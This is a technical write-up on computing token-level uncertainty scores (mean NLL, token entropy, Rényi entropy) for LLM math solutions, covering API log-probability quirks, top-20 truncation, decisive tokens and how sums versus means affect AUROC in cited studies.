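Many evaluators run open models with the free program vLLM. According to its user guide, the current engine, V1, returns raw log-probabilities by default, computed before temperature and penalty adjustments. The `logprobs-mode` setting can switch to processed values, which include the effects of temperature and truncation. An evaluator who uses the defaults with a temperature of 0.6 therefore samples tokens from one distribution and scores them with another.

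Upgrading the software can change what the numbers mean. *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026), an article from the software company ServiceNow, describes a case in PipelineRL, a reinforcement learning system for training models. PipelineRL was designed to use processed log-probabilities, but after the move to V1 it received raw ones. This shifted their average, and training diverged from the earlier run. Switching the setting removed the shift, but the runs still differed. The engineers also had to change caching and scheduling defaults, match the way the old engine loaded updated weights, and compute the model's final layer in 32-bit precision. Weight updates matter only during training, but numerical precision can affect any record of token probabilities.

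Commercial interfaces can be less clear. The entries for log-probabilities, temperature and top-p on OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* do not specify whether the returned values are calculated before or after temperature and top-p are applied. In the forum thread *Is there a way to receive the top_p probabilities?*, a user wrote that top-p does not shorten the returned list of candidates. This suggests that the values come from before truncation, but it is only one user's remark and does not show whether they also come from before temperature is applied.

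A short test can show whether an interface returns raw or processed log-probabilities. The evaluator requests one token for the same prompt at temperatures 1 and 0.5, then compares the log-probabilities of the two most likely candidates. For the toy distribution, the difference between A and B is 0.693 nats. If the interface returns raw values, the difference will be about the same at both temperatures. If it returns processed values, the difference will double to 1.386 at temperature 0.5, a change too large to be confused with small discrepancies between runs.

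According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability, temperature and top-p settings from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that option, so outside evaluators cannot compute mean NLL or token entropy for them. Other models in the family, such as GPT-6 Luna, do offer it, but the scores then apply only to the model with its reasoning turned off. Evaluators can still compute answer entropy for all of these models because it does not require token probabilities.

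When the software permits it, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation is the cleanest way to compare the two scores. Yang and colleagues instead sampled at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 and computed both NLL and entropy from the truncated, rescaled distribution. This keeps the two scores consistent, but they then measure the uncertainty of the model as deployed, without the unlikely tokens that truncation removes. An evaluator measuring the model's own confidence should use raw values.

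### When only the top 20 probabilities are available

OpenAI's interface returns at most 20 candidates per position, so an evaluator who wants token entropy has to do something about the rest.

Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and each of 1,000 others has 0.0001. The true entropy is 1.016 nats, of which the 1,000 unlikely tokens contribute 0.921. The top 20 candidates have a total probability of 0.9019, leaving 0.0981 for the 981 tokens that the interface does not return. There are three common ways to handle this remainder.

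| Treatment of the missing 0.0981 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| None needed: all probabilities known | 1.016 |
| Lump it into a single extra outcome | 0.340 |
| Leave it out of the sum | 0.112 |
| Rescale the top 20 to add up to 1 | 0.021 |

All three estimates are too low, and the one from rescaling is too low by a factor of almost 50. Rescaling gives the missing tokens zero probability, which raises the most likely token's probability from 0.9 to 0.998.

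Lumping has the advantage that its error is easy to describe. If $r$ is the missing probability and $H_{\text{tail}}$ is the entropy among the missing tokens alone, then

$$H = H_{\text{lumped}} + r\,H_{\text{tail}}.$$

Here $H_{\text{tail}}$ is ln 981, or 6.889 nats, and multiplying it by 0.0981 gives the missing 0.676. In practice the evaluator does not know $H_{\text{tail}}$, but its value cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of missing tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the true entropy in this example must therefore be between 0.340 and 1.469. This range narrows as the remainder shrinks. If the missing probability is only 0.001, the error is at most 0.012 nats. Saving the remainder at each position shows where the estimate is reliable.

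Lumping can be less accurate than rescaling. If 40 tokens are equally likely, the true entropy is 3.689 nats, but rescaling gives 2.996 and lumping gives 2.191. Such flat distributions are unusual in mathematical solutions, however.

Published work uses more than one of these methods. *Certain but not Probable?* used the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model, grouped the remaining probability into an "other" token, and described the resulting entropy as probably a slight underestimate. That description is reasonable if the remaining probability is small, but in the example above, grouping misses two-thirds of the entropy. Raghu and Pandev (2026), in *Don't Blink*, rescaled the top 20 instead. Both papers report entropy in bits, so their figures must be multiplied by 0.693 to compare them with values in nats.

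An entropy estimate can be far too low and still help to separate correct from incorrect answers. Raghu and Pandev tested three image-reasoning models on three benchmarks, one of them mathematical. In all nine combinations, incorrect answers had higher average entropy over the full response than correct ones. Although the estimates were too low, they may have preserved the order of the responses well enough.

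The software library scorio, which computes confidence scores from saved log-probabilities, also rescales the top candidates. Its documentation describes the result as a biased proxy that in practice rises and falls with the exact value, but rescaling can reverse the order of two positions. For example, a position with two possible tokens, at 0.99 and 0.01, has an entropy of 0.056 nats. The position with 1,000 unlikely tokens has a true entropy 18 times as high, but after rescaling it appears less uncertain, at 0.021 nats. Lumping preserves the correct order in this case.

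Mean NLL avoids the problem if the interface returns the probability of every token the model draws. At the same position, the surprisal is 0.105 nats nine times out of ten and 9.210 otherwise, which averages to the true entropy of 1.016. A single draw is a poor estimate, with a standard deviation of 2.73 nats, but averaging over 1,000 such positions reduces the standard deviation to 0.086, much smaller than the lumping error of 0.676. An evaluator with limited access may therefore estimate average entropy better from the sampled tokens than from the top 20 candidates, as long as the tokens are sampled from the raw distribution. With top-p 0.9, the model would draw the most likely token every time, and mean NLL would be 0.105.

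Even the sampled token's log-probability may be missing. OpenAI's interface returns it only if the token is among the 20 most likely, and otherwise returns the placeholder −9999.0. One placeholder in a trace of 1,000 tokens adds 10 nats to mean NLL, more than 50 times the difference between correct and incorrect responses in *REWIND*. The automatic check in the scorio code rejects infinite values but accepts −9999 because it is finite.

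The placeholder does not always mark an unlikely token. In the forum thread *Logprob Value of -9999 in API Responses*, a user of two versions of GPT-4o reported it for ordinary brackets and colons. If the tokens really were unlikely, deleting these entries overstates the model's confidence in the trace. A token outside the top 20 can be no more probable than the 20th candidate, which gives a minimum for its surprisal. If the 20th candidate has probability 0.0001, for example, the surprisal is at least 9.210 nats. The evaluator can replace the placeholder with this minimum and report how many tokens were affected, or exclude the trace if there are many.

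Google's interface for its Gemini models lists the chosen tokens separately from the top candidates. According to Google Cloud's reference, a chosen token may not be among those candidates, so code that looks for it there can fail.

### When another model does the scoring

If the log-probabilities are missing or come from the wrong distribution, an evaluator with access to the model can recover them by scoring the finished text. The evaluator runs the model on the problem and solution together and records the probability of each token given everything before it. This is called teacher forcing, because each next token comes from the supplied text rather than from the model's own output. With the same model, prompt and numerical settings, it reproduces the raw probabilities from generation.

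Teacher forcing also works on text that the model did not write, but the result then has a different meaning. Let $q$ be the writer's distribution at some position and $p$ the scorer's. The expected surprisal is the cross-entropy between them:

$$-\sum_{v} q(v) \ln p(v) = H(q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The first term on the right is the writer's uncertainty, and the second is the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the writer's probabilities for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.802 nats. A scorer with the toy distribution (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) has an entropy of 0.898 nats. The cross-entropy is 1.175 nats, so the average surprisal under the scorer would overstate the uncertainty of both models.

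Sampling at temperature 0.5 and scoring with raw probabilities is a special case in which the processed distribution generates the text and the raw distribution scores it. The expected surprisal of 0.685 is the sum of the processed distribution's entropy, 0.594, and its divergence from the raw distribution, 0.091.

A person who writes a solution has no next-token distribution, so the solution's mean NLL measures only how predictable the text is to the scoring model. A correct but terse proof could have a higher mean NLL than a wordy, incorrect one in the scoring model's usual style, because the model would have written a fuller explanation. Scoring a model's solutions with its base model creates the same ambiguity.

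### Guo's comparison of entropy and cross-entropy

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, compared entropy with an average negative log-probability on mathematical solutions and got very different results from the two. Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the solutions to about 5,000 MATH problems, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did all the scoring.

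Guo divided each solution, or chain, into steps. After each step, Qwen3-8B received the problem, the steps so far and then the reference answer, one token at a time. Its next-token distributions over the answer gave two scores. One was the average entropy at the answer's token positions. The other was cross-entropy, here the average surprisal of the reference answer's own tokens:

$$\text{CE}(Y \mid C_k) = -\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|Y|} \ln p(y_t \mid C_k, y_{<t}),$$

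where $Y$ is the reference answer and $C_k$ is the problem together with the first $k$ steps. Because chains have different numbers of steps, Guo stretched or compressed the resulting curves to a common length by interpolation before averaging them.

Entropy fell steadily over chains that ended in a correct answer and stayed lower than in incorrect chains. In subjects where the model that wrote the chains was often wrong, entropy over incorrect chains typically stayed flat or rose. In easier subjects it sometimes fell, but it remained higher than in correct chains. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy ranged from 63% in intermediate algebra and precalculus to 95% in algebra. GPT-4o's solutions showed a similar overall pattern, though entropy fell faster and leveled off sooner.

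Guo reports cross-entropy only for the Qwen2.5-32B solutions. Cross-entropy tended to level off as the reasoning went on, with no consistent difference between correct and incorrect chains. It was often lower for incorrect chains, so Qwen3-8B often assigned higher probability to the right answer after reading reasoning that led to a wrong one. Guo concludes that higher confidence does not reliably imply correctness.

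Guo's result is the reverse of what one would expect. Suppose a chain argues for 180 when the correct answer is 204. A scorer that follows the argument should assign 180 a high probability, so entropy should be low and the surprisal of 204 high. Cross-entropy should then easily separate correct from incorrect chains, while entropy might not separate them at all.

Several features of the setup may have contributed. Guo describes an input in which the reference answer directly follows a reasoning step, without a phrase such as "the final answer is". Qwen3-8B may therefore have assigned a high probability to another step, in which case both scores partly measure whether the model predicted an answer at that point. Averaging over tokens also matters because a long answer with many predictable formatting symbols can have a low average even if its important digits are improbable. The correct and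 incorrect groups also contain different problems, so differences in difficulty and answer format could affect either score.

Entropy in this experiment depends partly on the answer key. At the first token of the answer, the scoring model's input contains only the problem and the reasoning, but at later tokens it also contains the beginning of the correct answer. Suppose numbers are split into digits and the reasoning leads to 180, but the correct answer starts with 2. The 2 contradicts the reasoning, so the model's uncertainty about the next digit may rise. Some of the separation between correct and incorrect reasoning could therefore come from this conflict, which would not be available to a user without the answer key. Guo acknowledges that the method relies on reference answers and needs testing on other datasets and with other scoring models.

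The experiment shows that two scores computed from the same distributions can behave very differently. But Guo presents the separation as averaged curves, without AUROCs or significance tests, so it is unclear how often entropy would rank a given pair of chains correctly.

The failure of cross-entropy also doesn't show that mean NLL fails, because the two measures score different tokens under different models. Mean NLL uses the writing model's own tokens and probabilities. Guo's cross-entropy averages the surprisals of a few answer tokens from the benchmark, under a model that wrote neither the answer nor the reasoning. When a chain is incorrect, this cross-entropy doesn't score the answer the chain reached. A direct test would save Qwen2.5-32B's probabilities for its own tokens and compare mean NLL with mean token entropy on the same correct and incorrect solutions.

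### What to log and report

- The model that wrote each solution and the model that scored it, with their versions, numerical precision and inference software.
- The exact prompt, the temperature, the top-p value and any other sampling adjustments, such as repetition penalties.
- Whether the log-probabilities are raw or processed, and how the evaluator established this.
- The log-probability of every sampled token, whether the averages include the end token, and the number of placeholders or missing values.
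- The entropy at each position from the full vocabulary or, failing that, the top candidates, the missing probability and the method for handling it.
- The unit, nats or bits.
- Whether each solution ended normally or hit the length limit.

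## Why the two measures part when solutions are sorted by correctness

Mean NLL and mean token entropy match on average over all the tokens a model might draw. They can differ systematically among correct solutions, even if the evaluator has recorded every probability perfectly, because sorting by correctness selects solutions partly by which tokens the model drew.

### One decisive token

Suppose many traces for one problem share the same opening and then reach a position with two possible tokens, one that always leads to the correct answer and one that never does. Every trace has the same next-token distribution at this position, so correct and incorrect traces have the same entropy there. Their surprisal differs because the correct traces all drew one token and the incorrect traces all drew the other.

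| Probability of the right token | Traces | Entropy (nats) | Surprisal (nats) | Surprisal minus entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Correct (70%) | 0.611 | 0.357 | −0.254 |
| 0.7 | Incorrect (30%) | 0.611 | 1.204 | +0.593 |
| 0.2 | Correct (20%) | 0.500 | 1.609 | +1.109 |
| 0.2 | Incorrect (80%) | 0.500 | 0.223 | −0.277 |

The gaps in the last column cancel when weighted by each group's share of the traces. For the first pair, 0.7 × (−0.254) + 0.3 × 0.593 is zero, apart from rounding. Surprisal and entropy therefore agree on average across all traces, but not within either group.

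Surprisal is lower for the token the model prefers, whether or not that token is right. When traces are ranked by surprisal at the fork, the AUROC is 1 if the right token has probability 0.7 and 0 if it has probability 0.2. Entropy at the fork has an AUROC of 0.5 in both cases, because it is fixed before the token is sampled, so it is the same for every trace.

Real tokens seldom settle the outcome completely. Let $c(v)$ be the chance that a trace ends correctly after the model draws token $v$, and let $\bar c$ be the average of $c(v)$ weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Given the text so far,

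$$\mathbb{E}[s_t - H_t \mid \text{correct}] = \frac{\text{Cov}(s_t, c)}{\bar c}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s_t - H_t \mid \text{incorrect}] = -\frac{\text{Cov}(s_t, c)}{1 - \bar c}.$$

The covariance is negative if more probable tokens tend to be more likely to lead to a correct answer, in which case correct traces have lower surprisal. It is zero if the choice of token has no effect on correctness. Suppose the token with probability 0.7 now leads to the correct answer 90% of the time, and the other token does so 30% of the time because the model sometimes catches its mistake. The difference in average surprisal between incorrect and correct traces then shrinks from 0.847 nats to 0.530.

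### A small effect in a long solution

If the traces are 2,000 tokens long and otherwise identical, a difference of 0.847 nats at one position changes mean NLL by only 0.0004. Other uncertain positions can easily hide it. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, found that 20% of the tokens in a sample of a million had an entropy above 0.672 nats. At that rate, a 2,000-token trace would have about 400 positions with higher entropy than the decisive fork. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the related objection that average entropy may be about the same for a solution that gets through several difficult forks as for a simple one.

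A solution may contain many decisive tokens, but there is a limit to how far they can separate the two measures. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of mean NLL minus mean token entropy over all traces, and let $c$ be the fraction of traces that are correct. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{mean NLL} - \text{mean token entropy} \mid \text{correct}]\,\bigr| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}}.$$

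With a variance of 0.5 per token, $\sigma$ is 0.016 nats at 2,000 tokens. If half the traces are correct, mean NLL and mean token entropy can differ by at most 0.016 nats among the correct traces, and by at most the same amount in the opposite direction among the incorrect ones. The difference in mean NLL between the two groups is therefore within 0.032 nats of the difference in mean token entropy. If only 10% of the traces are correct, the limit for the correct ones rises to 0.047 nats.

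A difference of 0.2 nats between correct and incorrect traces of this length would therefore have to appear in both measures. Most of it would have to come from tokens before and after the decisive ones, at positions where the two groups have different next-token distributions.

### Decisive tokens in real solutions

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for decisive tokens in solutions from seven small open models. Each model wrote one solution to each of 100 problems from MATH500, 100 from GSM1K (a newer test modeled on GSM8K) and all 30 from AIME 2025. After every token, the researchers had the model complete the solution 64 times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. A token counted as a "cliff" if this success rate fell by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error, which in practice meant at least 0.18.

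In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to find the sum of the distinct prime factors of 1,092 (2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13). It wrote a second 7 where the 3 should have been, and most continuations from there were wrong. The model answered 22 instead of 25.

Ko and colleagues sorted the 709 cliffs in the 1,610 solutions into three types. In the first type, the model drew a token other than its most likely one, similar to the example where the right token has probability 0.7. This type made up 18% of cliffs for Qwen3-8B and 62% for Llama-3.2-1B. In the second type, the model drew its most likely token at an uncertain position, as when the right token has probability 0.2. This type made up 25% to 42% of cliffs, depending on the model.

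The remaining type of cliff occurs at a token with a probability above 0.99. These cliffs made up 48% of the total for Qwen3-8B, but they are almost certainly measurement errors. The success rate before a token is the average of the success rates after each possible token, weighted by their probabilities. If one token has probability 0.99, the alternatives share the remaining 0.01, so drawing the likely token can lower the true success rate by at most 0.01. A measured fall of 0.18 must come almost entirely from chance variation among the 64 completions. Testing every token of every solution will produce some false positives like this. The finding that 38% to 82% of cliffs were the model's first choice therefore overstates how often the preferred token causes a failure.

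Fresh completions confirm that many of the other cliffs are real. In incorrect GSM1K solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, completions started just before the first cliff were correct 60% of the time, compared with 23% for those started just after it. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 38% and 36%, but these came from only four solutions. Ko and colleagues also replaced 17 unlikely cliff tokens from Qwen3-8B with the model's most likely token, and the success rate rose in 15 cases.

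Of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff, 116 were still correct. In one of these, by Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic.

### After a wrong turn

A wrong turn can raise later entropy if its consequences conflict with something else in the problem. For example, a model that has miscalculated a length may later arrive at a negative area. Its next-token distribution may then be spread over continuing, checking its arithmetic and starting again. If a wrong turn at token 200 raises entropy by 0.05 nats at each of the remaining 1,800 positions, mean token entropy rises by 0.045 nats, about 100 times the effect of the fork itself. Mean NLL should rise by about the same amount, because surprisal still equals entropy on average after the fork, apart from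 the effect of any further decisive tokens.

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a small reasoning model's solutions to competition problems. They split each solution into paragraphs and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each was valid, with human checks. Entropy spiked where a valid paragraph gave way to an invalid one, and invalid paragraphs had higher entropy overall. More than 85% of these transitions came in the first 30% of the solution. In over 20% of failed solutions, at least one new attempt from the last valid paragraph reached the right answer, so these failures were partly due to chance in sampling.

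The experiment does not show that entropy stays high after a mistake. Gemini evaluated each paragraph in light of the preceding ones and marked it invalid only if it introduced an error, so a paragraph that correctly built on an earlier mistake could count as valid. Only one paragraph was invalid in 43.5% of the solutions, even though incorrect solutions tended to continue long after the first error. Zhu and colleagues describe this later reasoning as "locally coherent but globally incorrect."

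Coherent reasoning from a false line, such as 12 × 13 = 166, can be very predictable, so both measures may be as low as they would be after a correct line. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that low entropy can reflect either confident convergence or premature commitment to a wrong path, and high entropy either useful exploration or confusion. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) compares a correct and an incorrect solution from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and finds the same pattern in both, with high entropy at possible decision points and low entropy as the model carries out the chosen steps. This comparison shows that correct and incorrect solutions can share a pattern, but two solutions are too few to show how often they do.

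*ERR+* (2026) found a clearer difference by tracking the average entropy of all tokens generated so far. On one AIME problem, this average fell steadily in a correct solution after an exploratory start, but stayed high in an incorrect solution from the same model. Curves averaged over many solutions also fell more sharply for correct ones. But these curves combine different problems, so some of the difference may be because correct solutions come more often from easy problems.

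### Uncertainty about wording

Entropy can also be high when the choice of word doesn't affect the answer. Suppose a model is equally likely to begin its next sentence with "so", "thus", "hence" or "therefore". The entropy is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, and so is the surprisal of whichever word the model draws. If one 2,000-token trace has 50 such positions and another has 30, their means differ by 0.014 nats on both measures, which is over 30 times the effect of the decisive token.

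*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) separates some of this uncertainty by dividing the vocabulary into "scaffold" tokens, such as connectives and formatting, and content tokens. If the scaffold tokens have total probability $s$, the entropy at a position is

$$H = \bigl[-s\ln s - (1-s)\ln(1-s)\bigr] + s\,H_{\text{scaffold}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}.$$

The bracketed term is the uncertainty about which kind of token comes next, and the other two terms are the uncertainty within each kind. The paper constructs two positions to show how total entropy can mislead. The first has even odds of a connective and a content entropy of 0.08 nats, while the second has almost no chance of a connective and a content entropy of 1.34 nats. If the first has eight equally likely connectives, its total entropy is 0.693 + 1.040 + 0.040 = 1.773 nats. It therefore ranks as more uncertain than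 the second, although its content entropy is only about 6% as large.

A word list cannot catch every harmless choice. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), which studied models that compare figures in financial documents, gives the example of choosing between "company" and "company's". It tests the positions with the highest entropy by substituting other likely tokens, generating several continuations from each, and counting how often the final answer changes. The test needs no answer key, but generating the continuations takes far more computation than recording entropy.

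*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) measured entropy in incorrect AIME solutions from four models and found it consistently high just after a paragraph break and near zero at a typical position. Breaks made up 2–3% of positions. Positions within two tokens of a break would make up roughly 10–15% of the text, but they included 18–35% of the most uncertain positions. High entropy alone cannot establish the paper's conclusion that every break is a forking point, because a paragraph can open in many ways that lead to the same answer.

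Numbers tend to have low entropy. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes this partly to the small choice of digits. The study shortened solutions from six models and measured how often each model still gave the right answer. Keeping only the tokens that contained digits, along with the internal states the model had computed for them in the full solution, recovered almost all the original accuracy on AIME 2025 with 10–20% of the tokens. Keeping high-entropy tokens instead gave no comparable benefit. The internal states could also carry information from the deleted text, so the digits alone may not explain the result. Still, the result suggests that much of a solution's mathematical content is in low-entropy tokens, while choices of wording contribute heavily to mean entropy.

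### The probability of a trace and of its answer

The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the traces that reach it, so the most likely trace may not end in the most likely answer. In an example adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), a model's first token is *a* with probability 0.4 or *b* with probability 0.6. After *a*, the only possible ending gives the answer 180. After *b*, three equally likely endings express the same solution in different words and give the answer 204.

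| Trace | Answer | Probability of the trace | Mean NLL | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and its only ending | 180 | 0.40 | 0.458 | 0.337 |
| *b* and any one of its three endings | 204 | 0.20 | 0.805 | 0.886 |

The answer 204 has a probability of 0.60, but the trace ending in 180 is the most likely trace and scores better on both measures. Best-of-N selection by mean NLL or entropy would therefore return 180, while majority voting over enough samples would return 204. Wang and colleagues based majority voting on the hypothesis that correct solutions, even when their reasoning differs, agree on the answer more often than incorrect ones do. If 180 is correct, however, selection by either measure would return the correct answer and majority voting would not.

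Karan and Du use their version to distinguish two ways of favoring likely text. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities of individual tokens and rescales them, which in this example cuts the share of traces ending in 180 from 40% to 31%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole traces raises that share to 57%. Their sampling method approximates the second way. On MATH500, it improved the accuracy of models without reasoning training almost as much as reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the more likely traces were more often correct on those problems.

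Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, try to combine trace probabilities with voting. They divide the error in a confidence estimate into estimation error, which comes from having a limited number of samples, and model error, which remains even if the probabilities are known exactly. A vote estimates an answer's probability from its share of $n$ samples, so its estimation error shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$. Choosing by trace probability has a smaller estimation error for likely traces but usually a larger model error, because it doesn't account for how many other traces reach the same answer.

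They instead add up the exact probabilities of the distinct sampled traces that end in each answer, much as semantic entropy does for each cluster of outputs.

If $k$ traces lead to the answer, the estimation error shrinks exponentially with the number of samples $n$, roughly as $(1 - P(a \mid x)/k)^n$. In the example, the answer 204 has three traces with probability 0.2 each, and the chance of missing any particular one in 20 samples is about 1%. Zhou, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that convergence slows for improbable answers. For long solutions, it is also slow for probable answers, because $k$ is enormous and even 128 samples would miss nearly all of an answer's probability.

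The probabilities in their experiments must also differ from those in the theory. Raw trace probabilities would be close to zero. Choosing by perplexity was right 6% of the time on AIME, so with raw probabilities the average difference between confidence and accuracy would be about 6 percentage points. They report 89 points, so they must have rescaled the probabilities, perhaps by length or by comparing the sampled traces with one another.

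In practice, the combination helped a little. With 64 samples per MATH problem from InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, an open mathematics model, choosing by perplexity got 47.0% right, majority voting got 50.6%, and the full method, which also discards improbable traces, got 52.0%. On AIME problems, with 128 samples, the figures were 6.0%, 9.4% and 9.7%. Across three models and four mathematics benchmarks, voting beat perplexity in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was the smallest model on MathOdyssey, where perplexity got 16.6% right and voting got 14.5%.

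## From token scores to one score per solution: means, sums, windows and answer spans

The surprisal or entropy scores of individual tokens must be combined into one number per solution. Mean NLL and mean token entropy weight all tokens equally, so a token in a decisive step counts no more than a comma. Alternatives are to sum the token scores, average only the least likely tokens, use the least confident stretch of tokens, or score only the ending or the answer. This choice can affect the AUROC far more than the choice between surprisal and entropy.

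Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens. Every tenth token has probability 0.3, and the others, including those of the answer, have probability 0.99. If the model then repeats "the final answer is 204" for another 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.99, several of the scores change even though the mathematics is the same.

| Rule | What it assumes | Solution alone | With repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
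| Mean surprisal | All tokens are equally informative and length is irrelevant | 0.129 | 0.070 |
| Summed surprisal | Every further uncertain step adds to the risk of error | 129.4 | 139.5 |
| Mean probability of the least likely 10% of tokens | A few uncertain tokens reveal an error | 0.300 | 0.645 |
| Highest mean surprisal in any 500-token window | One bad stretch can spoil a solution | 0.129 | 0.129 |
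| Mean surprisal of the last 500 tokens | Trouble shows near the end | 0.129 | 0.010 |
| Mean surprisal of the answer's tokens | The model is less sure of a wrong answer | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Repetition makes the solution look more confident when measured by the mean, the average over unlikely tokens or the score for the final stretch. But it slightly raises the sum, which makes the solution look a little less confident by that measure.

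The sum has the opposite weakness. Like the raw product of probabilities, it favors short solutions. A 500-token solution with a mean NLL of 0.20 totals 100 nats, so it scores better than a 2,000-token solution with a mean NLL of 0.15, which totals 300, even if the first is short only because the model skipped a necessary step. Scoring the answer alone has a different weakness, since a model can be nearly certain of an answer that follows from an earlier mistake.

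### Sums and means on MATH500 and GSM8K

In *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026) compared sums with means for four models on 500 problems from each benchmark. They generated solutions with Power-SMC, a faster way to do the whole-trace sharpening that Karan and Du proposed, which aims to sample traces in proportion to the fourth power of their probability. Power-SMC extends 32 partial solutions in parallel. When their weights become too uneven, it discards those with low weights and duplicates those with high ones. It returns one answer per problem, so the AUROCs compare answers to different problems.

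The researchers also tried sums of Rényi entropy, a family that includes ordinary entropy as the limit at order 1:

$$H_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\ln\sum_{v} p(v)^\beta.$$

Lower orders of Rényi entropy give unlikely tokens more influence. For the toy distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.988 nats at order 1/2, 0.898 at order 1 and 0.661 at order 4. The exponential of the order-1/2 value, 2.68, is the smallest average number of independent random guesses needed to hit the model's next token.

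The table gives the AUROCs. Length counts shorter solutions as more confident, and agreement measures how far the particles share the same answer.

| Benchmark and model | Summed log-probability | Summed entropy | Summed order-1/2 entropy | Mean token entropy | Length | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.714 | 0.690 | 0.656 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.850 | 0.699 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
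| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.801 | 0.824 | 0.834 | 0.531 | 0.722 | 0.650 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.862 | 0.866 | 0.884 | 0.390 | 0.852 | 0.547 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.744 | 0.760 | 0.776 | 0.728 | 0.592 | 0.718 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.741 | 0.779 | 0.782 | 0.820 | 0.479 | 0.713 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.635 | 0.686 | 0.658 | 0.697 | 0.493 | 0.688 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.719 | 0.733 | 0.743 | 0.691 | 0.626 | 0.626 |

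On MATH500, the AUROCs of summed log-probability and summed entropy never differ by more than 0.023. Dividing the same entropies by length lowers the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.48, and for Llama-3.1-8B the result is worse than guessing. The choice between sum and mean therefore matters much more here than the choice between log-probability and entropy. Someone who compared only summed log-probability with mean token entropy could easily attribute to entropy a drop that comes from averaging.

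GSM8K reverses part of this pattern. Mean token entropy has the highest AUROC for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, although neither lead over summed order-1/2 entropy is significant. For these two models, shorter GSM8K solutions were no more likely to be correct than longer ones. Ranking the eight rows by the AUROC of length gives almost the same order as ranking them by summed entropy's gain over mean entropy, and that gain disappears where length is uninformative.

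Results across the difficulty levels in MATH500 are consistent with this. From the easiest level to the hardest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 91% to 57%, and its average summed order-4 entropy rose from 12.8 to 32.6 nats. Mean token entropy barely changed, from 0.088 to 0.090. This suggests that harder problems mainly required more tokens, without making the typical token more uncertain.

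Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report log-probability only as a sum, including in the appendices, so there is no AUROC for mean NLL to compare with that of mean token entropy. Dividing summed order-1/2 entropy by length cut its AUROC from 0.850 to 0.708 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, and the AUROC of summed NLL would probably fall by a similar amount. The theorem that the gap between mean NLL and mean entropy shrinks in long traces doesn't confirm this, because Power-SMC draws tokens at an effective temperature of 0.25 with top-p 0.9 and then scores them with raw probabilities.

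The small lead of summed entropy over summed log-probability is also hard to interpret, because the entropy figures average over all the particles still generating at each step, while log-probability describes only the returned solution. For entropy of order 1/2, the paper partly separates the effect of the measure from the effect of using all the particles. Computed along the returned solution alone, the summed entropy still beat log-probability by 0.013 to 0.033 in the seven settings tested. Using all the particles added another 0.012 to 0.020 for three models on MATH500. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for ordinary entropy.

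Order 1/2 seems to be a compromise between two extremes. At infinite order, only the most likely token at each position counts, and the AUROC on MATH500 dropped to between 0.615 and 0.769. As the order approaches zero, each position's contribution approaches the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so the sum becomes a measure of length. At order 1/4, the sum's rank correlation with the number of decoding steps was already at least 0.93. The order-1/2 score still beat log-probability by 0.008 to 0.041 when computed from only the ten most likely tokens at each position, which is useful to an evaluator whose interface returns only 20 candidates.

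### How much of the sum is length?

Length alone reached 0.852 for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, close to the 0.862 for summed log-probability. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues checked whether the sums add anything beyond length by dividing each model's solutions into length quartiles and comparing correct with incorrect solutions only within the same quartile.

| MATH500, pairs within a length quartile | Summed log-probability | Summed entropy | Summed order-1/2 entropy | Mean token entropy |
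|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.813 | 0.821 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.823 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.760 | 0.789 | 0.804 | 0.715 |
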